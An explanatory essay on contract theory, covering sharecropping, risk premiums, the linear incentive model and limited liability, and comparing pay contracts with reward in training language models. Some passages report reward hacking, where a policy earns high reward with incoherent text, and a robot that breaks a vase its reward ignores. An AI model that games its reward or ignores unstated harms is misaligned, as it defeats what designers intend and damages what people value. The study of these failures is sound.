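# Risk Aversion as the Reason for Paying by Input, and Its Absence in Learning Systems

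## Paying for effort, paying for results, and training by reward

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how one party should pay another for work, and one of its oldest examples is a farm. A landlord owns a field and a tenant works it. The landlord can pay the tenant a fixed wage for hours worked under supervision. Or the landlord can stay away and let the tenant keep a share of the harvest, an arrangement that economists call sharecropping. Stiglitz (1974), in *Incentives and Risk Sharing in Sharecropping*, treated both as cases of a single formula, which in simplified notation reads:

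tenant's income = w + b × harvest

The incentive strength, b, is the share of each extra unit of measured performance that goes to the person doing the work. If b = 0, the tenant earns only the wage w. If w = 0, the tenant earns only a share of the crop. If b = 1 and w is negative, the tenant keeps the whole crop and pays the landlord a fixed rent.

Economists call the landlord the principal (the party that wants work done) and the tenant the agent (the party that does it). A wage for supervised hours is input pay because it depends on what the agent does, while a share of the crop is outcome pay because it depends on the result. The choice matters because the landlord usually can't see how hard the tenant works and has only the harvest as evidence. Ghatak and Pandey (2000), in *Contract choice in agriculture with joint moral hazard in effort and risk*, report from fieldwork in North Indian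 villages that landlords often did not monitor how sharecroppers applied fertilizer, mainly because monitoring cost too much, for instance when the plot was far from the landlord's home.

Paying for results changes what tenants do. Burchardi, Gulesci and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Hazard*, ran an experiment with 304 tenants in Uganda who had all agreed to keep half their crop. After the signing, the researchers let a randomly chosen group keep 75% instead. That group's plots produced about 60% more on average. Another group kept the 50% share and also received a lump sum, but its output did not rise significantly, so extra income alone does not explain the result.

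Even if a bigger share brings a bigger harvest, landlords don't always set b to 1. The best-known explanation is that harvests also depend on rain.

### What a gamble costs

Suppose a tenant's share is 144 in a wet year and 36 in a dry one, with even odds. The average is 90. Most people would rather have 90 for certain, and many would accept less. Economists call this preference risk aversion and model it with a utility function, a rule that turns income into satisfaction, in which each extra unit of income adds less satisfaction than the one before. If the rule is the square root, the wet year is worth 12 and the dry year 6, for an average of 9. A certain income of 81 is also worth 9, so 81 is the gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure sum this tenant values as much as the gamble. The gap between 90 and 81 is the risk premium, which HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* defines, following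 the economist John Pratt, as the most income a person would give up to avoid the risk.

The parameter r measures risk aversion. At r = 0, utility is a straight line, the certainty equivalent is the full 90, and the premium is zero.

Suppose the tenant could earn a steady 81 elsewhere. A landlord who pays a wage can hire the tenant for 81. A landlord who pays by share must give the tenant 90 on average, and the extra 9 compensates the tenant for the risk of bad weather without buying any more work. But a tenant who gets 81 whatever happens has no financial reason to weed. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016), an article on the award to the contract theorists Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström, describes this as a tension between insurance and incentives. It arises only if the two sides' interests conflict and the principal cannot fully observe what the agent does. Pay should lean towards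 a fixed salary where results are a noisy measure of effort. The standard model expresses this as a formula for b.

Much of the reasoning about when to pay for effort and when to pay for results depends on those 9 units. Machine learning designers make a choice that looks very similar, but it is not clear that the 9 units exist in their case.

### How training by reward works

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does. The system has a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each action it could take in a given situation. In a language model, the policy is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The reward is a number that the designer's scoring procedure gives to an action or a result. The return is the total reward over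 one attempt at the task, and the horizon, H, is the number of steps in that attempt.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the classic recipe for training chatbots. Developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect people's judgments of its answers and fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. In domains such as mathematics, the scores can come from an automatic check of the answer instead.

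The adjustment itself is simple in outline. Policy-gradient methods let the system act, look at the reward, and make the action more probable if the reward beat a reference value, the baseline. Take a policy with two actions, A and B, and one adjustable number θ, where the probability of A is 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0 the odds are even. After a trial in which the system chose A, the basic method changes θ by

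step size × (reward − baseline) × (1 − probability of A)

With a step size of 1, a baseline of 0.5 and a reward of 1, θ rises from 0 to 0.25, and the probability of A goes from 50% to about 56%.

If the reward is noisy, so that the system gets 3 or −1 with equal probability instead of always getting 1, the average reward is still 1. θ moves to 1.25 after a reward of 3 and to −0.75 after a reward of −1, which averages 0.25, as before. The noise makes individual steps vary, so the designer needs more trials to see the trend, but it doesn't change the average step. The tenant does require a risk premium, because square-root utility is concave and makes a gamble worth less than its average payoff. The learner has no such premium because its update rule is linear in the reward.

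### From the contract to the training run

The farm contract and the training run match up roughly as follows.

| On the farm | In training |
|---|---|
| Landlord (principal) | Designer |
| Tenant (agent) | System being trained |
| Pay | Reward |
| Wage for supervised hours (input pay) | Score for each step (process supervision) |
| Share of the harvest (outcome pay) | Score for the final result (outcome supervision) |
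| Cost of effort | KL penalty, where the designer uses one |
| Right to refuse the contract | Nothing |

The last two rows need some defending. A tenant's effort is costly because work is tiring, and the landlord has to pay enough to make up for it. A neural network does not tire. The nearest thing it has is the KL penalty, a charge during training for moving away from the starting model's behaviour (KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). The designer then trains the policy to maximise

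average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

where β sets the size of the charge.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a starting model answers a question with a political slant 90% of the time and neutrally 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the designer uses those values as rewards and sets β to 1, the best policy under the penalty still gives the slanted answer about 77% of the time, because a larger shift would add more penalty than reward. If the designer widens the gap, with rewards of 0 and 3, the neutral answer's probability rises from 23% to 69%. A landlord who raises b gets more work out of a tenant for much the same reason, and Wang and colleagues describe their model as conceptually related to contract design. They also cap the reward, because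 a policy that moves too far from the starting model can score highly with incoherent text.

Their formula shows two further contrasts with the farm. If a coin flip between 0 and 4 replaces the reward of 2, the best policy is still 77 to 23, since only average reward enters the objective. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the policy either, because it depends only on the difference between them. A landlord who added 10 to the tenant's income would be 10 poorer every season. The designer pays nothing to hand out rewards, although producing accurate scores may be expensive.

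Still, the KL penalty is an imperfect stand-in for effort. The designer chooses the size of the penalty, whereas a landlord cannot choose how tiring it is to dig. The penalty also applies to unfamiliar behaviour rather than laborious behaviour, so a long and careful answer incurs no penalty if the starting model would have written it anyway. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent training runs leave the penalty out. In those runs, the objective has no term that corresponds to effort.

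The right to refuse has no counterpart in training, and this matters more. Economists model this right as the participation constraint, which requires that the agent be at least as well off accepting the contract as refusing it. On the farm, the landlord paid the 9 units because the tenant could otherwise have left for the steady 81. A system in training has no other job to go to and doesn't agree to any terms. So the principal doesn't bear a risk premium in the usual way, because the update rule doesn't penalise noise and the system doesn't have to be persuaded to accept a contract.

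### Gaps in the contract

The most developed version of this analogy has little to do with risk. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a reward function to an incomplete contract. A complete contract would align the agent perfectly with the principal by specifying the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Nobody can write one, because people fail to foresee contingencies, drafting takes time, and some of what matters is impossible to describe or verify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions have gaps for similar reasons, and that misspecified rewards are therefore routine and largely unavoidable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, where a complete contract would need the right reward for every possible pairing of prompt and answer.

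One of their examples, taken from earlier work on AI safety, is a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. A vase appears in its path. The reward function has no term for vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human mover paid on the same terms would walk around the vase, because law and custom supply what the contract leaves out. The mover would expect to pay for the damage, lose future work, or at least feel bad about it.

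Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also point out limits to the comparison. Human agents have their own interests, so a contract has to give them a reason to cooperate. The designer sets an AI agent's goal, so in principle the two share it, and they conflict only when the stated reward differs from what the designer wants. People and machines also don't bargain over the reward function as employers and workers bargain over pay. But these differences don't make the vase less likely to break, and the explanation doesn't depend on the mover's attitude to risk.

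### A signal and a payment

Reward in training differs from a wage, which a tenant wants before signing and spends afterwards. It is an input to a calculation that alters the policy, and the altered policy doesn't necessarily pursue reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes this case for policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. Suppose a designer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do so, and those computations may concern trash and cans without involving the button. Turner adds that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that reliably accompanies it. Critics of the essay reply that more capable systems, which plan by predicting consequences, may well come to pursue reward for its own sake. Turner accepts that this could happen and claims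 only that it isn't the default.

*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) studies payments to a finished system, where the principal cannot control the agent's training and has to influence it from outside. The agent already has its own reward function, and the principal offers it payments that depend on outcomes. This is a contract in the full sense because each payment adds to the agent's reward and comes out of the principal's. The paper assumes that the agent maximises its average total reward, which amounts to setting r = 0, but a real trained model might not behave that way.

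A model can learn to avoid risk in money even when its update rule is neutral about risk in reward. Suppose a designer trains a system to manage a budget and sets the reward equal to the square root of the money it ends up with. The system must choose between the tenant's gamble, 144 or 36, and a certain 85. The gamble earns an average reward of 9 and the sure sum about 9.2, so training pushes the policy towards the sure sum, although the gamble is worth 5 more on average. A language model might also pick up some caution from the human writing it learned from. Only tests on finished models can settle that, and researchers have run some.

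So the 9 units disappear when reward is a training signal. But economists have other reasons for paying by input, so it doesn't follow that designers should always score results and ignore methods. In *The Tenuous Tradeoff Between Risk and Incentives*, Prendergast (2000) argues that firms monitor inputs when they know what workers should be doing and pay for output when they don't. Ghatak and Pandey assume that landlord and tenant are both indifferent to risk. A fixed rent would then normally be the best contract, but they show that sharecropping can be better if the tenant has no wealth to lose and can secretly choose riskier ways of farming. Neither argument requires a risk-averse worker. Other arguments fail when r is zero, so it matters which of the economists' conclusions about pay depend on risk aversion.

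## Contract models in which the worker dislikes risk

In the farm example, the extra 9 units came from one particular gamble. To choose the tenant's share, b, a landlord also needs to know how fast the premium grows as b rises, and how much more the tenant works. Economists usually work this out with a model of one worker, one task and one season. Corgnet, Hernan-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *Against the Odds!*, call it the LEN model, for linear pay, exponential utility and normally distributed noise.

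### The linear model

A worker chooses an effort level e, which the landlord cannot see. Output is e + ε, where ε is the effect of weather, pests and anything else outside the worker's control. ε is normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ². The landlord pays a + b × output, where a is the fixed wage (the w of the farm formula). Effort is as unpleasant to the worker as losing ce²/2 in pay, so each extra unit of effort is more unpleasant than the last.

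The worker's utility is −exp(−r × (pay − effort cost)). People with this utility function would give up the same sum to avoid a given gamble whether they were rich or poor, so economists say they have constant absolute risk aversion. This assumption isn't very realistic, but it makes the risk premium easy to calculate.

Pay averages a + be and has variance b²σ². If income follows a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, the average of exp(−r × income) is exp(−rm + r²v/2). A certain income of m − rv/2 would give the same number, so the risk premium is rv/2. For this contract it comes to

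rb²σ²/2

Doubling b doubles the swings in the worker's pay and quadruples the premium.

Subtracting the premium and the effort cost from average pay gives the worker's certainty equivalent:

a + be − ce²/2 − rb²σ²/2

The worker chooses e to maximize this. An extra unit of effort brings in b and costs ce, so the worker stops at e = b/c. Neither r nor σ² appears in that result, so a more risk-averse worker works just as hard under the same contract but needs a higher wage to sign it.

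The landlord sets a just high enough for the worker to accept. If the worker's alternative is worth zero, average pay has to cover the effort cost and the risk premium, and the landlord keeps the rest of the output:

surplus = b/c − b²/(2c) − rb²σ²/2

Raising b slightly increases output, net of effort cost, at a rate of (1 − b)/c. It increases the premium at a rate of rbσ². The best b is where the two rates are equal:

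b = 1/(1 + rcσ²)

Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), derives the same formula with the curvature of the effort cost in place of c. Incentives should be weaker when the worker is more risk-averse, when output is noisier, or when c is high. A worker with a high c barely responds to a bigger share, so the landlord would be paying for risk and getting little extra work in return. At r = 0, the formula gives b = 1.

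### One example in numbers

Let c = 1, r = 2 and σ² = 1. The best b is then 1/3.

| Contract | Effort | Effort cost | Risk premium | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage (b = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b = 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/18 | 1/9 | 1/6 |
| b = 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Full outcome pay (b = 1) | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| Landlord sees effort and pays for it | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Full outcome pay gets the most work out of the worker, but the risk premium alone uses up the entire average harvest. Any share above 2/3, including full outcome pay, leaves the landlord worse off than paying a flat wage and getting no work.

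A landlord who could see effort would offer a sure 1/2 to a worker who puts in e = 1, and nothing to one who doesn't. The worker would bear no risk and the surplus would be 1/2. Observing effort is therefore worth up to 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3, and the landlord should hire a supervisor who costs less than that. This gain is the risk-based case for input pay, and it grows with the noise. If σ² rises from 1 to 4, the best b falls to 1/9 and the value of observing effort rises to 4/9.

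Of the original 1/3, 1/9 is risk premium and 2/9 is the value of work that the landlord decides not to buy because buying it would raise the premium. A researcher who looked only at the premiums workers receive would miss most of the cost of risk.

### What a bad harvest proves

The linear model fixes the shape of the contract in advance. Hart and Grossman (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, gave a method that leaves the shape open. For each action the worker might take, the principal finds the cheapest pay scheme that would induce it, then picks the action whose average benefit most exceeds that cost. They showed that finding the cheapest scheme is a convex programming problem, a well-behaved kind of optimisation, as long as the worker's attitude to gambles over income doesn't depend on the action.

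Suppose careful weeding lowers the satisfaction of the tenant with square-root utility by 1 unit and raises the chance of a good harvest from 1/2 to 3/4. The tenant could get a steady 81 elsewhere, which is worth 9 units, so pay must be worth at least 10 units on average or the tenant leaves. Pay after a good harvest must also be worth at least 4 units more than pay after a bad one, or the tenant doesn't weed, because weeding improves the odds by only a quarter. The cheapest contract that meets both conditions pays 121 after a good harvest and 49 after a bad one, worth 11 and 7 units.

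Average pay is then 103. A landlord who could watch the weeding would pay a flat 100, so hidden effort costs the landlord 3 on average. The landlord should ask for weeding only if it adds more than 22 to the average harvest (103 − 81). If effort were visible, the threshold would be 19 (100 − 81).

Compared with the flat 10 units, the tenant gains 1 after a good harvest and loses 3 after a bad one. The penalty is larger because a bad harvest is stronger evidence about whether the tenant weeded. A bad harvest is twice as likely if the tenant neglected the weeding, while a good harvest is only one and a half times as likely if the tenant did it. The general rule in Holmström's lecture is that pay should move above or below a flat wage according to how strongly the result indicates high effort rather than low effort. The best contract therefore sets pay as if the landlord were using the harvest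 to infer whether the tenant weeded, even though the landlord already knows that the tenant did, because the contract makes weeding worthwhile.

### When an extra signal is worth using

If pay works like inference, it should use whatever helps the inference. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) considers a principal who sees the output and a second signal, such as an overseer's report. The main theorem is that "a signal is valuable if and only if it is informative". Here "valuable" means that a contract using the signal can make both sides better off, and "informative" means that the signal carries some information about the worker's action that the output doesn't.

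Shavell's *Risk Sharing and Incentives in the Principal and Agent Relationship* (1979) compared the same two situations, one in which the principal knows only the outcome and one in which the principal also has imperfect information about what the agent did. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for Holmström's Nobel, credits Shavell with the "if" half of the theorem and Holmström with both halves.

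The "if" half holds even for very noisy signals, which is surprising because paying on an unreliable report seems to add to the worker's risk. If the landlord in the worked example adds an overseer who reports effort with an error variance of 9, nine times that of the harvest, the best linear contract puts nine-tenths of the incentive on the harvest and one-tenth on the report. The two errors partly cancel, so the effective variance falls from 1 to 0.9 and the surplus rises from 0.167 to 0.179. An overseer as accurate as the harvest would halve the variance and raise the surplus to 1/4.

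A worker's hours and methods are almost by definition informative about effort, so Holmström's 1979 theorem is a general argument for basing some pay on inputs as well as outcomes. Holmström concluded that both parties can gain from even the most casual supervision. The paper assumes a risk-averse agent throughout, on the grounds that the problem of hidden effort can be avoided if the agent is not risk-averse.

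Signals about luck are also useful in setting pay. In one of Holmström's examples, a repairman earns more the longer a machine runs before it breaks down. If the parties can tell which component failed, the repairman should earn more for the same running time when that component could not have been maintained. In another example, a natural disaster destroys a crop. The harvest then contains no information about how hard anyone worked, so farm workers shouldn't bear the loss beyond their ordinary share of the risk. Measuring rainfall or checking the neighbours' fields would likewise help a landlord judge how much of a poor harvest was due to bad luck.

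Holmström's lecture illustrates the "only if" half with burglary insurance. Suppose a good lock makes a break-in less likely but doesn't affect how much a burglar takes. The insurer should charge the owner a fixed deductible after a break-in and cover the rest of the loss, however large. The size of the loss adds no evidence about the lock beyond the break-in itself, so making the owner pay more after a big loss would add risk without making the owner more careful.

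Holmström pointed out limits to the theorem. It doesn't give the size of the gain, which was 0.012 in the case of the bad overseer, so it doesn't show whether an overseer is worth the wages. It can also fail if the parties have already restricted themselves to a simple type of contract.

### Why a straight line

Nothing so far explains why pay should rise in a straight line with output. In the repairman example, with a particular utility function and pattern of breakdowns, the best pay is (1/4 + x/2)², where x is the running time, so each extra day of running adds more to pay than the day before.

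Normal noise causes a worse problem, because it allows a contract that does better than the linear one. If the noise always lay between 0 and 1, output below the agreed effort would prove neglect. The landlord could pay a flat wage and threaten a heavy penalty for any such result, and a diligent worker would never suffer it. Normal noise has no hard limits, but the economist James Mirrlees showed that a similar contract works almost as well. As Holmström explains, a result far enough out in the lower tail is overwhelming evidence of low effort. The landlord pays a flat wage except after a catastrophic harvest, and then imposes a terrible punishment. By making the threshold lower and the punishment harsher, the landlord can get as close as desired to the surplus available with visible effort. In the worked example that would be nearly 1/2, so a landlord who settled for a linear contract and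 1/6 would be making a mistake.

People don't sign contracts like that. Holmström and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, trace the problem to the assumption that the worker acts only once. Actual workers can see how the season is going and adjust. In his lecture, Holmström gives the example of a salesperson with a monthly target. If the salesperson has already met the target, or can't reach it in the time left, they may hold back sales to get a head start on the next month. With a fixed commission, every sale is worth the same amount, so the salesperson gains nothing by delaying one.

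In the simplest version of their model, the worker makes one sale or none in each period and chooses effort for that period knowing everything that has happened so far. The principal may base pay on the full record in any way. The best scheme is a base wage plus the same bonus for every sale, whenever it occurs. This result depends heavily on constant absolute risk aversion. Good luck in January makes the worker richer but doesn't change the worker's attitude to February's gambles, so the two sides face the same problem every period and solve it in the same way.

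Holmström and Milgrom also give a continuous-time version, in which effort controls the trend of a randomly fluctuating total. It has the same solution as the one-season model with normal noise and linear pay. So on these assumptions, the linear contract with b = 1/(1 + rcσ²) is the best contract of any shape, and Mirrlees's punishments can no longer improve on it.

The assumptions are restrictive, though. In *A Primer on Tractable Incentive Contracts*, Edmans and Gabaix list them as exponential utility, a monetary cost of effort, normally distributed noise and continuous time. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences adds that the model does not explain why so many contracts have a floor, such as a salary that bad results cannot reduce.

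### A calibration for chief executives

The formula allows anything from a flat wage to the whole crop, depending on the numbers put into it. *Risk Aversion, Performance Pay, and the Principal-Agent Problem* (Haubrich, 1991) supplies numbers for American chief executives. The economists Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy had found that an executive's wealth rose by only $3.25 for every $1,000 gained by shareholders. If the executive is risk-neutral, the theory recommends a rise of $1,000. Jensen and Murphy saw this gap as a serious challenge to principal-agent theory.

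Haubrich's main case uses Hart and Grossman's method. The firm ends up worth either $300 million or $700 million, and the executive has three levels of effort. Each step up costs the executive about $100,000 and raises the chance of the good outcome by 2.5 percentage points, which is worth $10 million to shareholders. Haubrich tries values of r from 0.125 to 1.125 per million dollars. At 0.125, the executive would pay about $62,000 to avoid a coin flip between winning and losing $1 million, which seems modest, but would want a premium of $194 million for bearing all the uncertainty in the firm's value.

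At lower values of r, the best contract gives the executive between $10 and $30 per $1,000. When r is about 0.6 or higher, it gives nothing, because exponential utility has an upper limit, so no bonus is large enough to make a 2.5-point improvement in the odds worth the effort.

Haubrich also tried the linear model. With r = 1 and a standard deviation of $200 million in shareholder value, the best share is $1.38 per $1,000, less than half of what Jensen and Murphy observed. Even at this share, a typical swing in the firm's value changes the executive's pay by about $280,000.

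The main case supports the risk-aversion explanation less than it appears to. For an executive to put in $100,000 worth of effort to raise the chance of the good outcome by 2.5 percentage points, pay must be $4 million higher after the good outcome than after the bad one ($100,000 divided by 0.025). The firm's value differs by $400 million between the two outcomes, so the executive's share is 1%, or $10 per $1,000. Risk aversion hardly affects that calculation, and Haubrich gets roughly the same figure when r is so small that the executive is practically indifferent to risk. Because the executive has only three options, a bigger share wouldn't induce more effort, and even the slightest dislike of risk rules it out. In the linear model, by contrast, effort can always rise a bit further, and the risk premium does limit incentives.

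The linear figure is sensitive to its inputs as well. Cutting the effort-cost parameter from 0.018 to a tenth of that raises the figure from $1.38 to nearly $14, and raising r from 0.025 to 2.5 lowers it from $47 to less than $1. With more extreme assumptions in the main model, Haubrich gets $999 per $1,000 in one case and a few thousandths of a cent in another. The calculations show that a share as low as $3.25 is compatible with the theory, though Haubrich doesn't present them as a test of it.

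### Risk as the only possible culprit

The linear formula can match any share between 0 and 1. A sharecropper's half implies that rcσ² = 1, and an executive's $3.25 per $1,000 implies that it is about 307. Researchers seldom observe r, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes, so they can't check whether the implied value is right. A weak incentive is therefore poor evidence that risk aversion caused it. The formula's prediction that incentives weaken as noise increases is easier to test, but *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast 2002), the journal version of the 2000 paper, finds little support for it in contract data.

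The trade-off also depends on the shape of the worker's preferences. Corgnet and colleagues model workers who dislike variance but enjoy a small chance of a very large gain. For some of these workers the trade-off disappears, and for others it reverses, so that the best b rises with risk.

Risk is the main drawback of outcome pay in the linear model only because the assumptions rule out the other candidates. Output is exactly what the landlord wants, and each extra unit of effort adds one unit of output. The worker has a single task and can't inflate the measure. Pay can go below zero, and in the worked example the worker would owe the landlord money in about 31% of seasons. The landlord knows r, c and σ². Under these assumptions, only the worker's dislike of risk can push b below 1. The model can show how large the cost of risk would be if the assumptions held, but it can't show that risk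 is the main reason real employers avoid outcome pay.

The 1/3 in favour of input pay has a similar weakness. It assumes that the supervisor sees effort perfectly and that the landlord knows which effort to ask for. The second assumption is Prendergast's condition for monitoring inputs.

Holmström observes that most employees are on fixed pay, but the formula gives a fixed wage (b = 0) only if the worker's risk aversion or the noise in the harvest is infinite. The lecture's explanation draws on the variety of tasks in most jobs and on the employer's power to direct work through rules and job design. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, had already shown that a fixed wage can be best even when good, objective measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives.

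## Contract results that lapse when the agent is indifferent to risk

If the worker in the linear model is indifferent to risk (r = 0), the formula b = 1/(1 + rcσ²) gives b = 1, so the worker keeps the whole crop. With c = 1, the worker puts in one unit of effort, at a cost of 1/2, and grows an average harvest of 1. The landlord sets the fixed part of pay at −1/2, which means the worker pays a rent of 1/2. The surplus is 1/2, the same as a landlord who could see effort would get, so hiring a supervisor to observe effort would add nothing.

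The change is gradual, so these results don't require r to be exactly zero. With σ² = 1, as before:

| Risk aversion (r) | Best b | Surplus | Value of observing effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 1/10 | 10/11 | 5/11 | 1/22 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

### Selling the job

Economists call the contract in the last row "selling the job to the agent." Harris and Raviv (1979) proved in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information* that no contract can improve on it if the agent is risk-neutral.

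If a tenant is risk-neutral, a fixed rent can replace any other contract without making either side worse off. Suppose a contract that depends on the harvest, a perfect record of the tenant's work and a rain gauge leaves the landlord with 40 on average. If the landlord instead charges a fixed rent of 40 and the tenant keeps everything else, the landlord gets for certain what used to be an average, and so is no worse off. A tenant who works exactly as before gets the same average income, which is all a risk-neutral tenant cares about, and will change how hard they work only if that is an improvement for them. The work record and the rain gauge are therefore no longer needed.

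The proof also covers a tenant who sees the weather before deciding how hard to work, as long as the cost of effort is simply subtracted from income. It fails for a risk-averse tenant because one step assumes that the tenant cares only about the average.

Three of the economists' conclusions lapse when there is no risk premium. One is that flat pay is useful as insurance. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, when effort isn't a problem, a risk-neutral principal should pay a risk-averse agent a constant wage, and a risk-neutral agent should insure a risk-averse principal. If neither side minds risk, it doesn't matter who carries it, so the landlord can choose the contract only for its effect on work.

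The second result that lapses is that incentives should be weaker in noisier settings. When risk aversion r is 2, raising the noise variance σ² from 1 to 4 cuts the best incentive strength b from 1/3 to 1/9. When r is 0, the best b stays at 1 even if σ² is 400.

The third is that any informative signal about effort belongs in the contract. In the earlier example, an unreliable overseer raised the surplus from 0.167 to 0.179. At r = 0 the surplus is 0.5 with or without the overseer. Holmström explained the value of such information as a saving: it gives the agent the same incentive while sacrificing less of the benefit of sharing risk. A risk-neutral agent gets no such benefit, so there is nothing to save. (A signal about effort may still help a learner to learn faster, but that is a different use for it.)

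### When the agent can't pay

Selling the job works only if the agent can afford it. In the linear example, the worker ends up owing money in about 31% of seasons at r = 0, as often as at r = 2, but the debts are three times as large. Many tenants couldn't pay such debts, and under many legal systems they wouldn't have to. Economists call a floor under the agent's pay limited liability, and in models with risk-neutral agents it explains many of the results that risk aversion explains in other models.

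Suppose the tenant who had to be persuaded to weed is now indifferent to risk and finds weeding as bad as losing 19 in income. As before, weeding raises the chance of a good harvest from 1/2 to 3/4, and the tenant could earn 81 elsewhere. Pay must average at least 100 (81 plus 19), and it must be at least 76 higher after a good harvest than after a bad one (19 divided by 1/4). Paying 119 after a good harvest and 43 after a bad one meets both conditions exactly. The landlord pays 100 on average, the same as if the weeding were visible.

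Now suppose pay can't fall below 81. The landlord still needs the gap of 76, so pay after a good harvest rises to 157 and average pay to 138. The tenant ends up 38 better off than necessary to accept the job. Weeding is worth doing if it adds more than 19 to the average harvest, but the landlord will now ask for it only if it adds more than 57. In the earlier version of the example, risk aversion raised that threshold only from 19 to 22.

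The floor also makes watching the tenant worthwhile again. A landlord who could see the weeding would save 38, and even an imperfect overseer helps. Suppose the overseer gives a favourable report with probability 3/4 if the tenant weeds and 1/2 if not, independently of the harvest. The landlord can then always pay 81 and add a bonus of 60.8 when both the harvest and the report are good. This costs 115.2 on average, 22.8 less than without the overseer.

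But Holmström's theorem is only partly restored. He pointed out that a principal can save money by investigating only after bad results, and that the investigation is still informative and therefore valuable. With a risk-neutral tenant whose pay has a floor, the landlord saves nothing by sending the overseer only after bad harvests. The floor rules out a penalty for an unfavourable report, and a bad harvest with a favourable report is still weaker evidence of weeding than a good harvest, so it is a poor time to pay a bonus.

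In *Limited Liability Contracts*, a working paper whose journal version appeared in 1983, Sappington studied an agent who signs the contract, then learns how productive the season will be, and may then quit without penalty. In the paper's numerical example, producing output x costs the agent (x/θ)², where θ is 1 in a bad season and 2 in a good one. The efficient outputs are 1/2 and 2. If the two seasons are equally likely, the principal could sell the job for 5/8. But in a bad season the agent would lose 3/8 even at the efficient output, and so would quit.

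The principal therefore has to pay for output season by season. The cheapest way to keep both outputs efficient is to pay 1/4 for an output of 1/2 and 19/16 for an output of 2. Producing 2 costs the agent only 1, and the extra 3/16 stops the agent from delivering only 1/2 in a good season. This leaves the principal about 0.53 on average. Lowering the bad-season target to 2/7 makes it less profitable for the agent to underproduce in a good season, which reduces the extra payment to 3/49 and raises the principal's average to about 0.57. So the principal chooses to give up useful work in bad seasons, although nobody in the model minds risk.

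In 1990 the economist Robert Innes applied the same friction to finance. If an entrepreneur can't lose more than the business earns, and the investor's receipts can't fall as earnings rise, the best contract between risk-neutral parties is debt. The entrepreneur gets nothing until the debt is repaid and everything after that. This encourages effort by concentrating the reward on good results, but it would be a poor contract for a risk-averse entrepreneur.

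Limited liability can also have the same effect as risk aversion. Suppose r = 0 in the linear model, but the worker has no money to pay a rent, so the fixed part of pay can't be negative. (This ignores the negative harvests that normal noise allows.) The landlord keeps (1 − b) of an average harvest of b, and b(1 − b) is largest when b = 1/2. In the model with risk aversion, a half share implied that rcσ² = 1, but here the share is a half with r = 0 and any value of σ². So an economist can infer very little about a sharecropper's attitude to risk from a half share.

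### The computer scientists' version

Researchers in algorithmic contract theory, the branch of computer science that studies how to compute good contracts, mostly assume that agents are risk-neutral and that payments to them have a floor. In *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) assume that both sides are risk-neutral and that payments are never negative. They say this restriction on payments, known as limited liability, also rules out trivial but unrealistic solutions. A footnote in *The Complexity of Contracts* (2020) compares limited liability to risk aversion, since both reflect a principal who has more money than the agent and is better placed to bear expenses and risks.

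The survey's running example has three possible results, worth 0, 1 and 7 to the principal. Doing nothing costs the agent nothing and yields 0. Moderate effort costs 1 and yields 1 or 7 with equal probability. High effort costs 2 and yields 7 five times out of six, and 1 otherwise. High effort creates the most value, an average of 6 minus the cost of 2, and without the floor the principal could sell the job to the agent for the full 4. With the floor, the best contract pays 3 for the top result and nothing otherwise. The agent then earns 2.5 on average, 0.5 more than the effort costs, and the principal keeps 3.5. The best contract that pays a fixed share of the proceeds gives the agent half and leaves the principal only 3.

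The losses can be much larger than this. *The cost of moral hazard and limited liability in the principal-agent problem* (Balmaceda, Balceiro and Correa) shows that in the worst case, the contract delivers only 1/n of the greatest achievable welfare, where n is the number of effort levels. This assumes that better results are always stronger evidence of higher effort. *Anonymous Contracts* (2026) studies contracts that must treat several agents alike. With a floor on payments, the principal may get far less than the total welfare available, especially if the agents' chances of success differ widely. Without a floor, the principal can capture all of it as long as no two agents have the same chance of success.

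### Free rewards and real budgets

None of this constrains a designer who trains a system by reward. The weeding contract needs a gap of 76 between its two payments, and the landlord cares a great deal whether they are 119 and 43 or 157 and 81. In training, only the gap matters. The designer gives up nothing by issuing rewards, and the system can't refuse them, so 19 and −57 would work just as well. The designer could even impose Mirrlees's rare but terrible punishments, although the system may have trouble learning from them.

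Restricting rewards to a fixed range, as some designers do, isn't much of an obstacle either. If the gap can't exceed 1, the designer can divide both the rewards and the KL coefficient β by 76 without changing the best policy.

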